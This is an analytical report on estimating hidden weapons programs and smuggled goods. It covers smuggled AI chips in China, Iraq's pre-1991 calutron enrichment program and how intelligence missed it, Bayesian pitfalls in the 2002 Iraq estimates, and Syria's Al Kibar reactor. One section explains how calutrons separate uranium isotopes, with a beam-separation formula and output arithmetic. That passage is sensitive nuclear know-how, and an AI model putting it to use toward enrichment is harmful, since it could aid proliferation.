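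Physical measurements can replace some of the records. Neutrons in a graphite reactor gradually change the isotope ratios of impurities such as titanium. Samples of the graphite can therefore show how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime, perhaps to within 2 percent, and an operator can't alter the graphite as he could a logbook.

After South Africa gave up its bombs, the agency's inspectors used the enrichment plant's old records to recalculate its output day by day. The accounts seemed to leave some uranium-235 unexplained, but samples confirmed that the plant's leftovers contained substantially more of it than the accounts recorded. The inspectors matched production to the declared stock to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 percent of the total. They concluded that they had no evidence of any missing, although 25 kilograms would be enough for one bomb.

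### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Nobody has a reliable total for the chips in China, so the smuggled number can't be found by subtracting the legal ones. *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz 2026), an April report from Epoch AI, instead estimates it from known smuggling cases. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

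Juniewicz estimated the same quantity in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, discounts the allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales up the rest to allow for undetected cases. The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. Both use simulations that draw thousands of plausible values for each uncertain input.

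| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The share of smuggling that is detected is the largest uncertainty in the diversion estimate. Juniewicz puts it at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent.

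Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other case rests on a residual, the gap between the number of chips imported and the number found. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or they might have been in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not check, so Juniewicz assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

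The resale estimate is only a partly independent check, because both estimates include some of the same chips and press reports. Averaging the two narrows the combined range, perhaps by more than their overlap justifies. Juniewicz's result is close to earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but ChinaTalk built on the Center's figures and Juniewicz borrowed part of its method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", though Quartz reports that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him.

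Comparing two countries' trade statistics can point to unreported shipments without relying on known smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is large enough that errors of 10 percent in each figure would barely matter. It also fits the incentives. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters do.

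Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs offices often record the same shipment differently. If Malaysian servers reach China through Singapore, Malaysia may list them as exports to Singapore while China lists them as imports from Malaysia. To test whether such differences explain the gap, an analyst could check whether it existed before the export controls and whether it also appears for goods that nobody needs to smuggle.

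The estimate of 660,000 covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. It does not show which buildings the chips are in, who owns them or what they compute, so it cannot be used to estimate how many a covert AI project might hold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials would need something like identity checks on customers to learn how China uses its chips. Even if investigators found 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in ordinary commercial data centres and subtracted them from the total, the number still missing could be anything from zero to 1.1 million.

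## Why estimates missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991

Before the Gulf War of January 1991, Western intelligence services knew a good deal about what Iraq was buying and correctly concluded that it wanted nuclear weapons. But they missed the largest part of the effort, which used giant electromagnets to enrich uranium.

### What the estimates said

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, just before it was due to start up. Israel was convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Albright (1997), who took part in the later inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi scientists had estimated the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that,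 and Israeli estimates were about four times as high as Iraq's. Producing the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb would have taken four years by Iraq's estimate and about one year by Israel's.

In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA reported that it could not identify a weapons program. It thought Iraq could not make bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help, and even then only if someone sold it a large reactor fairly soon. The agency also suspected that Iraq was interested in enriching uranium with lasers, but did not expect that to produce bomb material in the foreseeable future.

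Iraq's purchases then drew attention to centrifuges. *Early Western Assessments*, a Federation of American Scientists page, reports that Iraq had been seeking centrifuge parts and designs in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France since at least mid-1988. Iraq had no nuclear power stations that needed enriched fuel, so by early 1990 Western analysts were certain that it intended to build a secret centrifuge plant for weapons. They believed that it did not yet have any installation for making bomb material and was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant foreign support.

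In November 1990 American agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They based this estimate on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons program, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into intelligence on Iraq.

No British or Israeli estimate from 1990 seems to have been published. IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and in November 1990 they found it all in place. The agency did not estimate what Iraq might be hiding.

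### What Iraq had built

The American target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, and described sixteen of them as main facilities. Iraq had tried at least five ways of enriching uranium: electromagnets, gas centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, lasers and a chemical process.

Albright estimates that the enrichment work cost more than $1 billion. American experts cited in a 1991 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article thought Iraq might have spent several billion dollars on its whole nuclear program during the 1980s. The CIA said in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, although Albright thinks there were only a few hundred key people.

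How close Iraq was to a weapon depends on where the uranium would have come from. Its main electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was supposed to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. Albright calculates that the plant could have produced this amount no earlier than 1992 from slightly enriched uranium, or mid-1993 from natural uranium. He thinks technical problems would probably have added at least a year or two.

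In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq also ordered a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. The program was several months behind schedule when the bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors later judged that Iraq could have completed a nuclear explosive design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. A warhead small enough for a missile would have taken much longer.

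The estimates were more accurate about when Iraq would have a bomb than about the size of its program. Western analysts had given a date of 1995, and without the crash program Iraq might well have had its first bomb around the middle of the 1990s. Analysts had missed most of the program, but this affected their date less because the part they missed was working badly.

### How a calutron works

Electromagnetic separators are often called calutrons, after the University of California, where Ernest Lawrence invented them in the early 1940s. Operators heat a uranium compound and give the uranium atoms an electric charge. A high voltage drives the charged atoms in a beam through a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet. The magnet bends their path. Uranium-238 is slightly heavier than uranium-235 and turns less sharply, so after half a circle the two land in different places, where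 graphite pockets catch them. Operators open the chamber, remove the pockets and recover the uranium chemically.

The beams end up very close together. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008) give the distance between them for the standard design in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*:

distance = R × m ÷ M

The distance between the uranium-235 and uranium-238 beams equals the radius of their curve multiplied by the difference in mass between the ions and divided by their average mass. With a radius of 100 centimetres, the distance is 100 × 3 ÷ 238, or about 1.3 centimetres. A stronger beam carries more uranium but is harder to focus, so more uranium-238 lands in the pocket meant for uranium-235. A production machine therefore reaches only about 10 to 20 percent uranium-235, and a smaller, more precise machine has to enrich the product again.

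The method is also slow. A beam of one ampere running all year delivers about 78 kilograms of uranium, of which only 0.56 kilograms is uranium-235. Iraq planned to install 70 large separators at Tarmiya, each with beams totalling 0.6 amperes, and hoped they would be collecting uranium 55 percent of the time:

70 × 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.56 ≈ 13 kilograms of uranium-235 a year

That is nearly enough for one bomb a year by Iraq's goal. But Iraq had installed only eight of the large separators by January 1991. In November 1990, their best month, they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, roughly a twentieth of their design output. Together with the experimental machines at Tuwaitha, they made about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in all, containing about 74 grams of uranium-235. That was about half a percent of what Iraq wanted for its first bomb.

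### Why nobody expected calutrons

The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. At its peak in 1945, the plant at Oak Ridge had more than 1,100 separating units and nearly 25,000 workers. Afterwards the Americans abandoned the method for weapons because it was slow and expensive and used a lot of electricity. They saw so little future in it that by the mid-1950s they had declassified most of the technical details.

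Stories about Oak Ridge may have made calutrons seem even harder to hide than they were. The Bulletin article repeats a false claim that the plant's substations used more electricity than Canada produced during the war. Reed found that Oak Ridge never used even 1 percent of American electricity, and Canada generated far more than that.

Iraq used different criteria and needed a method that its own engineers could master and that foreign governments could not easily block. In a 1981 evaluation, it ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged centrifuges too difficult for the time being. The scientific literature described calutrons, the machines used for electromagnetic separation, in detail, and Iraq could make the main equipment for prototypes itself. Calutrons have no fast-moving parts, and each works independently, so one can break down without stopping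 the others. The Iraqis knew that the method would be costly, labour-intensive and wasteful of uranium, but they had oil money and a government willing to spend it.

Export controls also favoured calutrons over centrifuges. A centrifuge rotor spins so fast that it needs unusually strong materials, such as maraging steel or carbon fibre, and Iraq needed German specialists to help design its centrifuges. A calutron needs iron, copper coils, vacuum pumps and high-voltage power supplies, which have many other uses. The United States had never controlled exports of specific calutron components. Iraq still bought some equipment abroad, including coil winders for large electromagnets, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

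A 1982 report from Los Alamos warned that calutrons might attract a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large labour force. It listed 20 countries that had done research on calutrons, but Iraq was not among them.

### What happened to the early traces

Iraq's calutron program left traces for more than a decade before the war.

| Trace | What outsiders could have noticed | What happened |
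|---|---|---|
| Questions about a magnet at CERN, 1979 | An Iraqi engineer gave an implausible reason for his interest | Missed by governments |
| Osirak strike, 1981 | Iraq became more secretive | Seen, but misread as a setback to a plutonium program |
| Career of Jafar Dhia Jafar | A particle physicist stopped publishing and rose in Iraq's atomic energy commission | Apparently missed |
| Centrifuge purchases, from about 1988 | Orders for parts and designs in four European countries | Seen and understood, but taken for the main effort |
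| Vacuum pumps, 1989 | An order for 27 large pumps from a company in New York state | Seen and seized, but not linked to calutrons |
| Power supplies, 1990 | Four 45-kilovolt units from another New York company | Missed, because customs approved them without review |
| Construction at Tarmiya, from 1987 | A very large site, with a Yugoslav contractor | Bombed in 1991, but not recognised |
| Electricity at Tarmiya | Power lines from a substation half a kilometre away | Hidden, because Iraq buried the lines |

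The engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to ask how its scientists had built an unusual magnet. He said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, which this was not. André Gsponer, a physicist on the experiment, concluded that Iraq was thinking about calutrons. Gsponer mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets in a draft paper in 1980, but removed the reference, partly because he feared for his own and his former colleagues' safety. Several journals then rejected the shortened paper.

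Gsponer was right, but he overstates his case in calling calutrons the only plausible explanation. Jafar, who had sent the engineer, had worked at CERN with the physicist in charge of the magnet and might have wanted a similar one for research. A false explanation for the visit was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't prove that Iraq was enriching uranium.

Erkman and colleagues go further and argue that Western governments must have known about the program and left it alone because it was useful to their foreign policy. Their main evidence is that nobody acted, so this is also an inference from an absence. They do not rule out the simpler explanation that a remark about magnets by an unknown young physicist never reached an analyst who would have understood it.

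Jafar's publications might have provided another clue. He published 12 papers on particle physics between 1967 and 1976, the year after he returned to Baghdad, and then stopped. By 1979 he was vice chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission, which was an innocent reason to stop publishing. But an analyst could have noted that the country's senior nuclear official was an expert on accelerators, which use the same magnets, vacuum systems and ion beams as calutrons.

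The effect of the Osirak strike is still disputed. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the strike. Erkman and colleagues reply that the CERN visit shows Iraq was already studying calutrons. Both claims can be true, since Iraq seems to have explored the method in the 1970s but committed to a large program only after losing the reactor. The CIA correctly expected Iraq to continue more secretly, but did not foresee its switch from plutonium to enriched uranium.

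### What inspectors could see at Tuwaitha

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, usually about twice a year, but went only to the reactors and the places where Iraq kept its declared fuel. In 1987 Iraq started experimental separators in Building 80, also at Tuwaitha, and by the spring of 1988 these were enriching uranium. The inspectors had no declared material to check in that building and did not go in.

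In principle, the agency could have requested a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so to search for a hidden program. Without information from a government or a defector, it had little reason to choose Building 80.

The inspectors were checking the material that could have given Iraq a bomb soonest. Iraq had 12.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent and about 33 kilograms enriched to 80 percent, although reactor use had made some of it harder to turn into a weapon. Inspectors making regular visits would eventually have discovered that the fuel was missing, but if Iraq had removed it just after an inspection and kept to its six-month schedule for building a bomb, it could have finished at about the time they returned.

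### The defector, the trucks and the documents

The first physical evidence may have come before the war. In December 1990, Iraq released its Western hostages, some of whom it had held near nuclear sites. According to an unnamed official cited in the Bulletin, particles taken from the hostages, reportedly from their clothing, showed signs of calutron activity. American officials did not consider this conclusive until they had more direct evidence.

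In the spring of 1991 an Iraqi defector told the Americans about the calutrons, machines Iraq was using to enrich uranium. He was a young electrical engineer who had trained abroad. When he returned in May 1990 to bring his family out, the government forced him to work in the secret program. He knew many of the sites but did not know first-hand how much uranium the machines had produced. Press reports nevertheless attributed to him a figure of 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A leaked American intelligence estimate was 12 kilograms, which one official later called a severe worst case.

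By the time inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May, Iraq had removed the equipment and records from two buildings and demolished one of them. At Tarmiya, workers had torn out electrical and ventilation equipment, but they could not disguise the buildings. One had a power supply of over 100 megawatts, and there were cranes for taking calutrons apart, large cooling systems and chemical plants nearby.

On 23 June the inspectors went to a barracks at Abu Ghraib, where American intelligence had told them Iraq was storing equipment. Guards kept them out for three days while other Iraqis removed it. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at Fallujah. Guards there also refused to let them in, so some inspectors climbed a water tower and filmed 60 to 80 trucks leaving. Others chased the convoy in a jeep and filmed calutron parts on the trucks before Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

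Nine days later Iraq admitted to three enrichment programs, which it said were civilian. On 15 July the inspectors found a near copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. Iraq had built it without foreign contractors. If an enemy had found and destroyed Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat might have survived. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the electromagnetic program the biggest shock of the postwar inspections.

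The inspectors also looked for particles of uranium. Very little uranium-235 strays into a calutron's uranium-238 pocket, so traces of extremely depleted uranium in soil or on a wall are a sign of calutron enrichment. Inspectors take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any particles on the paper. These samples can reveal enrichment in a building that the operators have emptied, but they can't establish how much the operators produced. Iraq's calutrons made only 7.3 grams of uranium enriched above 20 percent, all in 1989. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official, said it was made to quiet critics of Jafar's program, which was behind schedule.

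The inspectors needed documents to estimate output. In July they calculated that Iraq could have made at most 3 kilograms of enriched uranium. This assumed that the separators at Tuwaitha had run continuously at a high rate for at least two years, but monthly progress reports that the team seized in Baghdad in September listed frequent breakdowns. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days when it refused to give its documents back.

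Inspectors at first misunderstood Iraq's statement that the main separators at Tuwaitha were available 35 percent of the time. They took it to mean 35 percent of the year at full output, which would have made about 900 grams of 7 percent enriched uranium in 1990. But the Iraqis meant the share of each run in which a machine was collecting any uranium at all, and the actual output was about 360 grams.

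Even with these powers, inspectors did not learn about the crash program until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges.

### Why the program went unnoticed

*Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* attributes much of the surprise to a coordinated deception that lasted for years. Iraq certainly tried to hide its work, and burying the power lines would have defeated an analyst who tried to trace them as Charles Reeves did in the Urals. But Iraq could hide the purpose of a site like Tarmiya more easily than its existence, since it covered about 800,000 square metres and a Yugoslav company had a contract worth about $110 million to build much of it.

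Analysts' wrong idea of how Iraq was enriching uranium probably mattered more. Once the defector had told the Americans about calutrons, inspectors recognised the plant at Tarmiya within weeks, although Iraq had stripped it. Before that, each purchase that fitted a centrifuge program had strengthened analysts' correct belief that Iraq was building one. Having found a real program, they had little reason to look for another that used technology from 1945.

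The limits on IAEA inspections explain why the agency missed Building 80, but not why the intelligence services did. The services might have missed the calutron program even if they had been looking for it. The inspectors were inside the buildings, but an analyst with satellite photographs would have seen only the outside. Calutrons give off a great deal of heat, but Iraq had not started large-scale production, so infrared sensors would have had little to detect. An insider could have explained what the buildings were for, but the Americans had no such source on the calutrons before the defector.

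The weakest part of the November 1990 estimate was its inference from a lack of evidence. Failing to find a program was only weak evidence against one unless the agencies would probably have detected it. To judge that, they needed to consider how detectable each possible method was, including methods they thought nobody would use. After the war the same agencies made the opposite error, and by 2002 some analysts were treating evidence against an Iraqi program as a sign that Iraq was hiding one.

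The assumption that states would not use old technology also persisted. In 2005 the National Academies' panel thought it "highly unlikely" that a state would secretly use electromagnetic separation or gaseous diffusion unless it could not develop or obtain centrifuges, which was Iraq's position in 1981.

### New rules for inspectors and exporters

In 1992 the main nuclear supplier countries agreed to control exports of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, including electromagnetic separators, large vacuum pumps and high-voltage power supplies. The IAEA's governing board also confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. North Korea refused the agency's request for one in 1993.

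Swipe sampling became a regular part of inspections during the 1990s. It has since revealed plutonium particles at North Korea's reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge plant.

The largest change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its nuclear research, even if it uses no nuclear material, and any manufacture of enrichment equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two if they are already there for an inspection. Under these rules, they could have asked to enter Building 80 at Tuwaitha.

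More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. It is also much less useful to inspectors at a site like Ash Sharqat, where Iraq had declared nothing. They can ask to take environmental samples at such a site to resolve a question about a country's declaration, but they first need some reason to suspect the site.

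## Combining weak traces without assuming concealment

American intelligence agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and by the autumn of 2002 most of them wrongly believed that Iraq had a new one. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that could serve as centrifuge rotors, it was looking for magnets and balancing machines, and some of its former nuclear scientists were working together again. No single sign was conclusive, but most of the agencies decided that together they showed a program. They were wrong partly because of how analysts combined the signs.

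### When five traces count as one

Suppose an analyst gives a country a 5 percent chance of having a secret program. She then finds five traces, each twice as likely with a program as without one. If the traces are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Her odds rise from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of about 63 percent.

But all five may stem from one event. Suppose a research institute has moved to a guarded site outside the capital. Its scientists stop coming to seminars, their children leave the local schools, a removal firm wins a large contract, the old building stands empty and the institute advertises for bus drivers. Once the analyst knows about the move, these traces add no further evidence of a program. If such a move is twice as likely with a program as without one, the five traces together have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability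 rises only to about 10 percent.

Most real cases fall between these two. For each new trace, the analyst has to estimate how much more likely it is with a program than without one, *given the traces she has already counted*. If the first trace has a ratio of 2 and each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.2, the combined ratio is about 4.1.

She also has to count the traces she looked for and did not find. Suppose each trace has a 60 percent chance of appearing with a program and a 30 percent chance without one. A missing trace then has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, or 0.57. If she looked for ten independent traces and found five, the five missing ones cancel nearly all of the support from the five she found.

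| What she has | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent traces | 32 | 63% |
| Five overlapping traces | 4.1 | 18% |
| Five traces of one event | 2 | 10% |
| Five independent traces found, five others missing | 1.9 | 9% |

Traces of a real program are always linked because the program causes them all, but this does not invalidate the calculation. The calculation goes wrong when one innocent cause could produce several traces, because the analyst then overestimates how unlikely they would be without a program. Occasionally, a link between traces strengthens the evidence. Retirement would explain why a physicist has stopped publishing, but it makes a large equipment order in his name harder to explain, so the two traces together are stronger evidence than their separate likelihood ratios suggest.

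### Five safeguards

An analyst can take the following precautions, in this order.

1. Write down beforehand what would count against the program. If inspectors visit the ten likeliest sites and find nothing, how far will the estimate fall? Someone who has not answered this before the visit will find it easy to explain the result away.
2. List innocent explanations, with help from people who know the subject. In the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert insisted that an object on a German test stand could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and this was the V-2, which burned liquid fuel.
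3. Trace each item to its origin. An agent's report that a factory has started up and a photograph of lorries outside it seem to confirm each other, but perhaps the agent only saw the lorries.
4. Look for the observation that best separates the hypotheses. Ten more purchases that would suit either a centrifuge plant or a rocket factory are worth less than one drawing of the rocket.
5. State confidence in each part of the conclusion. A country may certainly have a reactor and only possibly want it for bombs.

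### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was seeking tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for its 81-millimetre artillery rockets. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident. In a joint estimate in October 2002, most agencies described Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear program.

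The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies could have identified the tubes correctly at the time. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Fourteen countries had made rockets from that alloy. The Army center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had circulated them in August 2001.

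The tubes were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge showed that they could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country had run while building its first bombs.

Every agency agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. Many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency treated this as support for a nuclear program, but they also needed to consider how likely Iraq was to order the same tubes for rockets. Suppose Iraq had a 60 percent chance of ordering exactly these tubes if it wanted more rockets, because it already used them, and a 5 percent chance if it wanted centrifuges. An analyst who began 80 percent sure that the tubes were for centrifuges should then have dropped to 25 percent. These figures are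 only illustrative, but an exact match with a known rocket would not favour centrifuges under any reasonable figures.

One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that the Nasser was probably copied from. This would have been the best way to tell the two explanations apart, but in early September 2002 the CIA refused, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

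Other arguments that the tubes were meant for centrifuges failed equally simple checks. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. Iraq's demand for very precise dimensions was odd for a rocket, but also for a centrifuge, since Iraq would have had to alter the tubes substantially before using them as rotors.

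The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the rocket program best explained the tubes. It found no evidence of a centrifuge design that would have used them. But in the months before the war, Iraq accepted poorer tubes from its own factories for the same rockets, which left unclear why it had asked foreign suppliers for such precision. The Survey Group attributed the strict specifications largely to bureaucracy, saying that engineers under a demanding boss had tightened them to try to make the rockets more accurate or at least to look busy.

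### What the other traces rested on

The October estimate listed further signs besides the tubes. They look weaker once each is traced to its origin.

| Trace | What analysts made of it | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to buy a magnet production line | Parts for centrifuges, with staff from the old centrifuge program | Sources linked the magnets to missiles, and the staff had worked on calutrons |
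| Nuclear scientists working together again | Iraq was rebuilding its team | Iraq had kept or rehired them, but the Survey Group found no renewed weapons research |
| Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the tubes | The order had high priority | One foreign report, which two CIA officers remembered differently |
| Uranium from Niger | Iraq was seeking ore | Three reports from one foreign service, all based on forged documents |

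A careful reading would have discredited the Niger documents. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Copies reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon had serious doubts. The CIA did not withdraw the reports until April 2003. The Department of Energy was the only agency that gave the uranium claim much weight.

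One innocent cause could also have produced most of the genuine traces. In the late 1990s, as oil revenue grew, Saddam raised salaries in the military industries and at the atomic energy commission, and started new projects to employ former nuclear staff. A government rebuilding its conventional rocket and missile factories would want tubes, magnets and machine tools, and would hire the engineers it had. If that rebuilding explains both the purchases and the rehiring, they should have counted as little more than one trace.

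The analysts' expectations also linked the traces. They read ambiguous orders as nuclear partly because they already believed Iraq had a program, and then cited those orders as evidence for the program. In Bayesian terms, they used their prior probability once at the start and again in each likelihood ratio.

The commission also found that repetition in the short daily articles for the president made claims seem confirmed even when report after report came from the same source. In the worst case, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, relying largely on one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories. American officials received his reports through a foreign intelligence service that would not let them question him directly.

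### How concealment became the assumption

Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. The Army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took much the same view. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was little evidence for either rockets or centrifuges.

Analysts treated the lack of other evidence in a similar way. In 1997 they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its program, but they could not say whether the five to seven years it would need to make bomb material had already begun. In 1999 they still had no specific evidence, and in December 2000 Iraq still did not appear to have taken major steps toward restarting it. Iraq had more opportunity to do so after inspectors left in 1998, and analysts assumed that it also wanted to. In 2002 the CIA told policymakers how little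 information it had and suggested that this was partly because Iraq was hiding its work so well.

Inspectors returned in late 2002. The IAEA soon agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets, and on 7 March 2003 its director told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Even if inspectors had only a 50 percent chance of finding a real program in that time, an analyst who had been 70 percent sure of one should have lowered her estimate to about 54 percent. Keeping it at 70 percent would have made sense only if she believed the inspectors had no chance of finding a program.

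According to the WMD Commission, analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. A British committee under Lord Butler similarly thought that some British assessments had neglected alternative explanations and tested Iraq's declarations by a different standard of proof, which inclined analysts towards the worst case. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also criticised "over-reliance" on questionable human sources.

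The surprise of 1991 explains much of this, because in 2002 analysts worried about a second one. That experience justified lowering the estimate only a little after an unsuccessful search, but it never justified raising it. It was partly out of date by 2002, because bombing had wrecked most of Iraq's main nuclear sites, inspectors had spent years in the country, and sanctions made foreign equipment hard to get.

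### Was the judgment reasonable at the time?

Defenders of the agencies ask how anyone could have concluded that Saddam had no forbidden weapons. He had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and repeatedly obstructed them. According to the Survey Group, only a few of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks, so even a well-placed spy might not have known. Other countries had hidden real programs too. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* notes that South Africa revealed its bombs only in 1993, after dismantling them, and that American officials learned of India's 1998 test from CNN.

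Foreign intelligence services had reached the same general conclusion about Iraq. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because services exchange reports, and both Curveball's stories and the Niger uranium claim reached Washington that way. The British were more careful about the tubes. They thought the tubes could work in centrifuges after some modification, but said they had no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear program.

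The commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons programs become a presumption, and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was. It accepted part of the defence, and did not blame them for the suspicion itself or for failing to learn what so few Iraqis knew. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, although a Department of Energy analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The department had rejected the tubes as evidence but still endorsed the conclusion, based on the magnets, the scientists and the Niger uranium.

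This verdict seems fair and does not depend on hindsight. The State Department's intelligence bureau had the same evidence in 2002 and judged that it showed, at most, a limited effort to rebuild. It was reasonable then to believe that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and might be working on them, but not to call the tubes compelling evidence before comparing them with the rocket.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

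On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The following April, American officials described what they had known about it in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). For several years they had seen contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians but did not know what the project was. In 2005 they learned roughly where it was, and satellite images then showed a large, plain building with no visible cooling system, ventilation or heavy electricity supply.

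Syria was in fact hiding a reactor, which the analysts identified from photographs taken on the ground rather than from the building's plainness. They obtained dozens of these photographs in the spring of 2007, some taken before Syria had added a false roof and outer walls. These showed a reactor vessel under construction, with a pattern of tubes like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. To check that the photographs were of the right building, the analysts matched its windows, doors and holes with the satellite images.

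They then tested other explanations. A reactor for generating electricity would need power lines and switching equipment, and there were none. The site also lacked the fuel tanks and turbines of an oil-fired power station, and the outgoing pipes of an irrigation scheme. These absences were informative because the missing objects were large, necessary and easy to see from above. The argument against a research reactor was weaker. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* points out that officials said little except that Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

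The officials gave a separate level of confidence for each part of their conclusion.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, later higher |
| The reactor was to make plutonium for a weapons program | Low |

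The last level was low because analysts had detected none of the other parts expected of a weapons program. They had found no reprocessing plant in the region, and without one Syria could not have separated the plutonium from the used fuel. At the briefing, they also could not say where the uranium fuel would have come from. They reported these gaps rather than assuming that Syria had hidden the missing parts as well as it had hidden the reactor. One official said that the levels reflected lessons from earlier experience, which presumably included Iraq.

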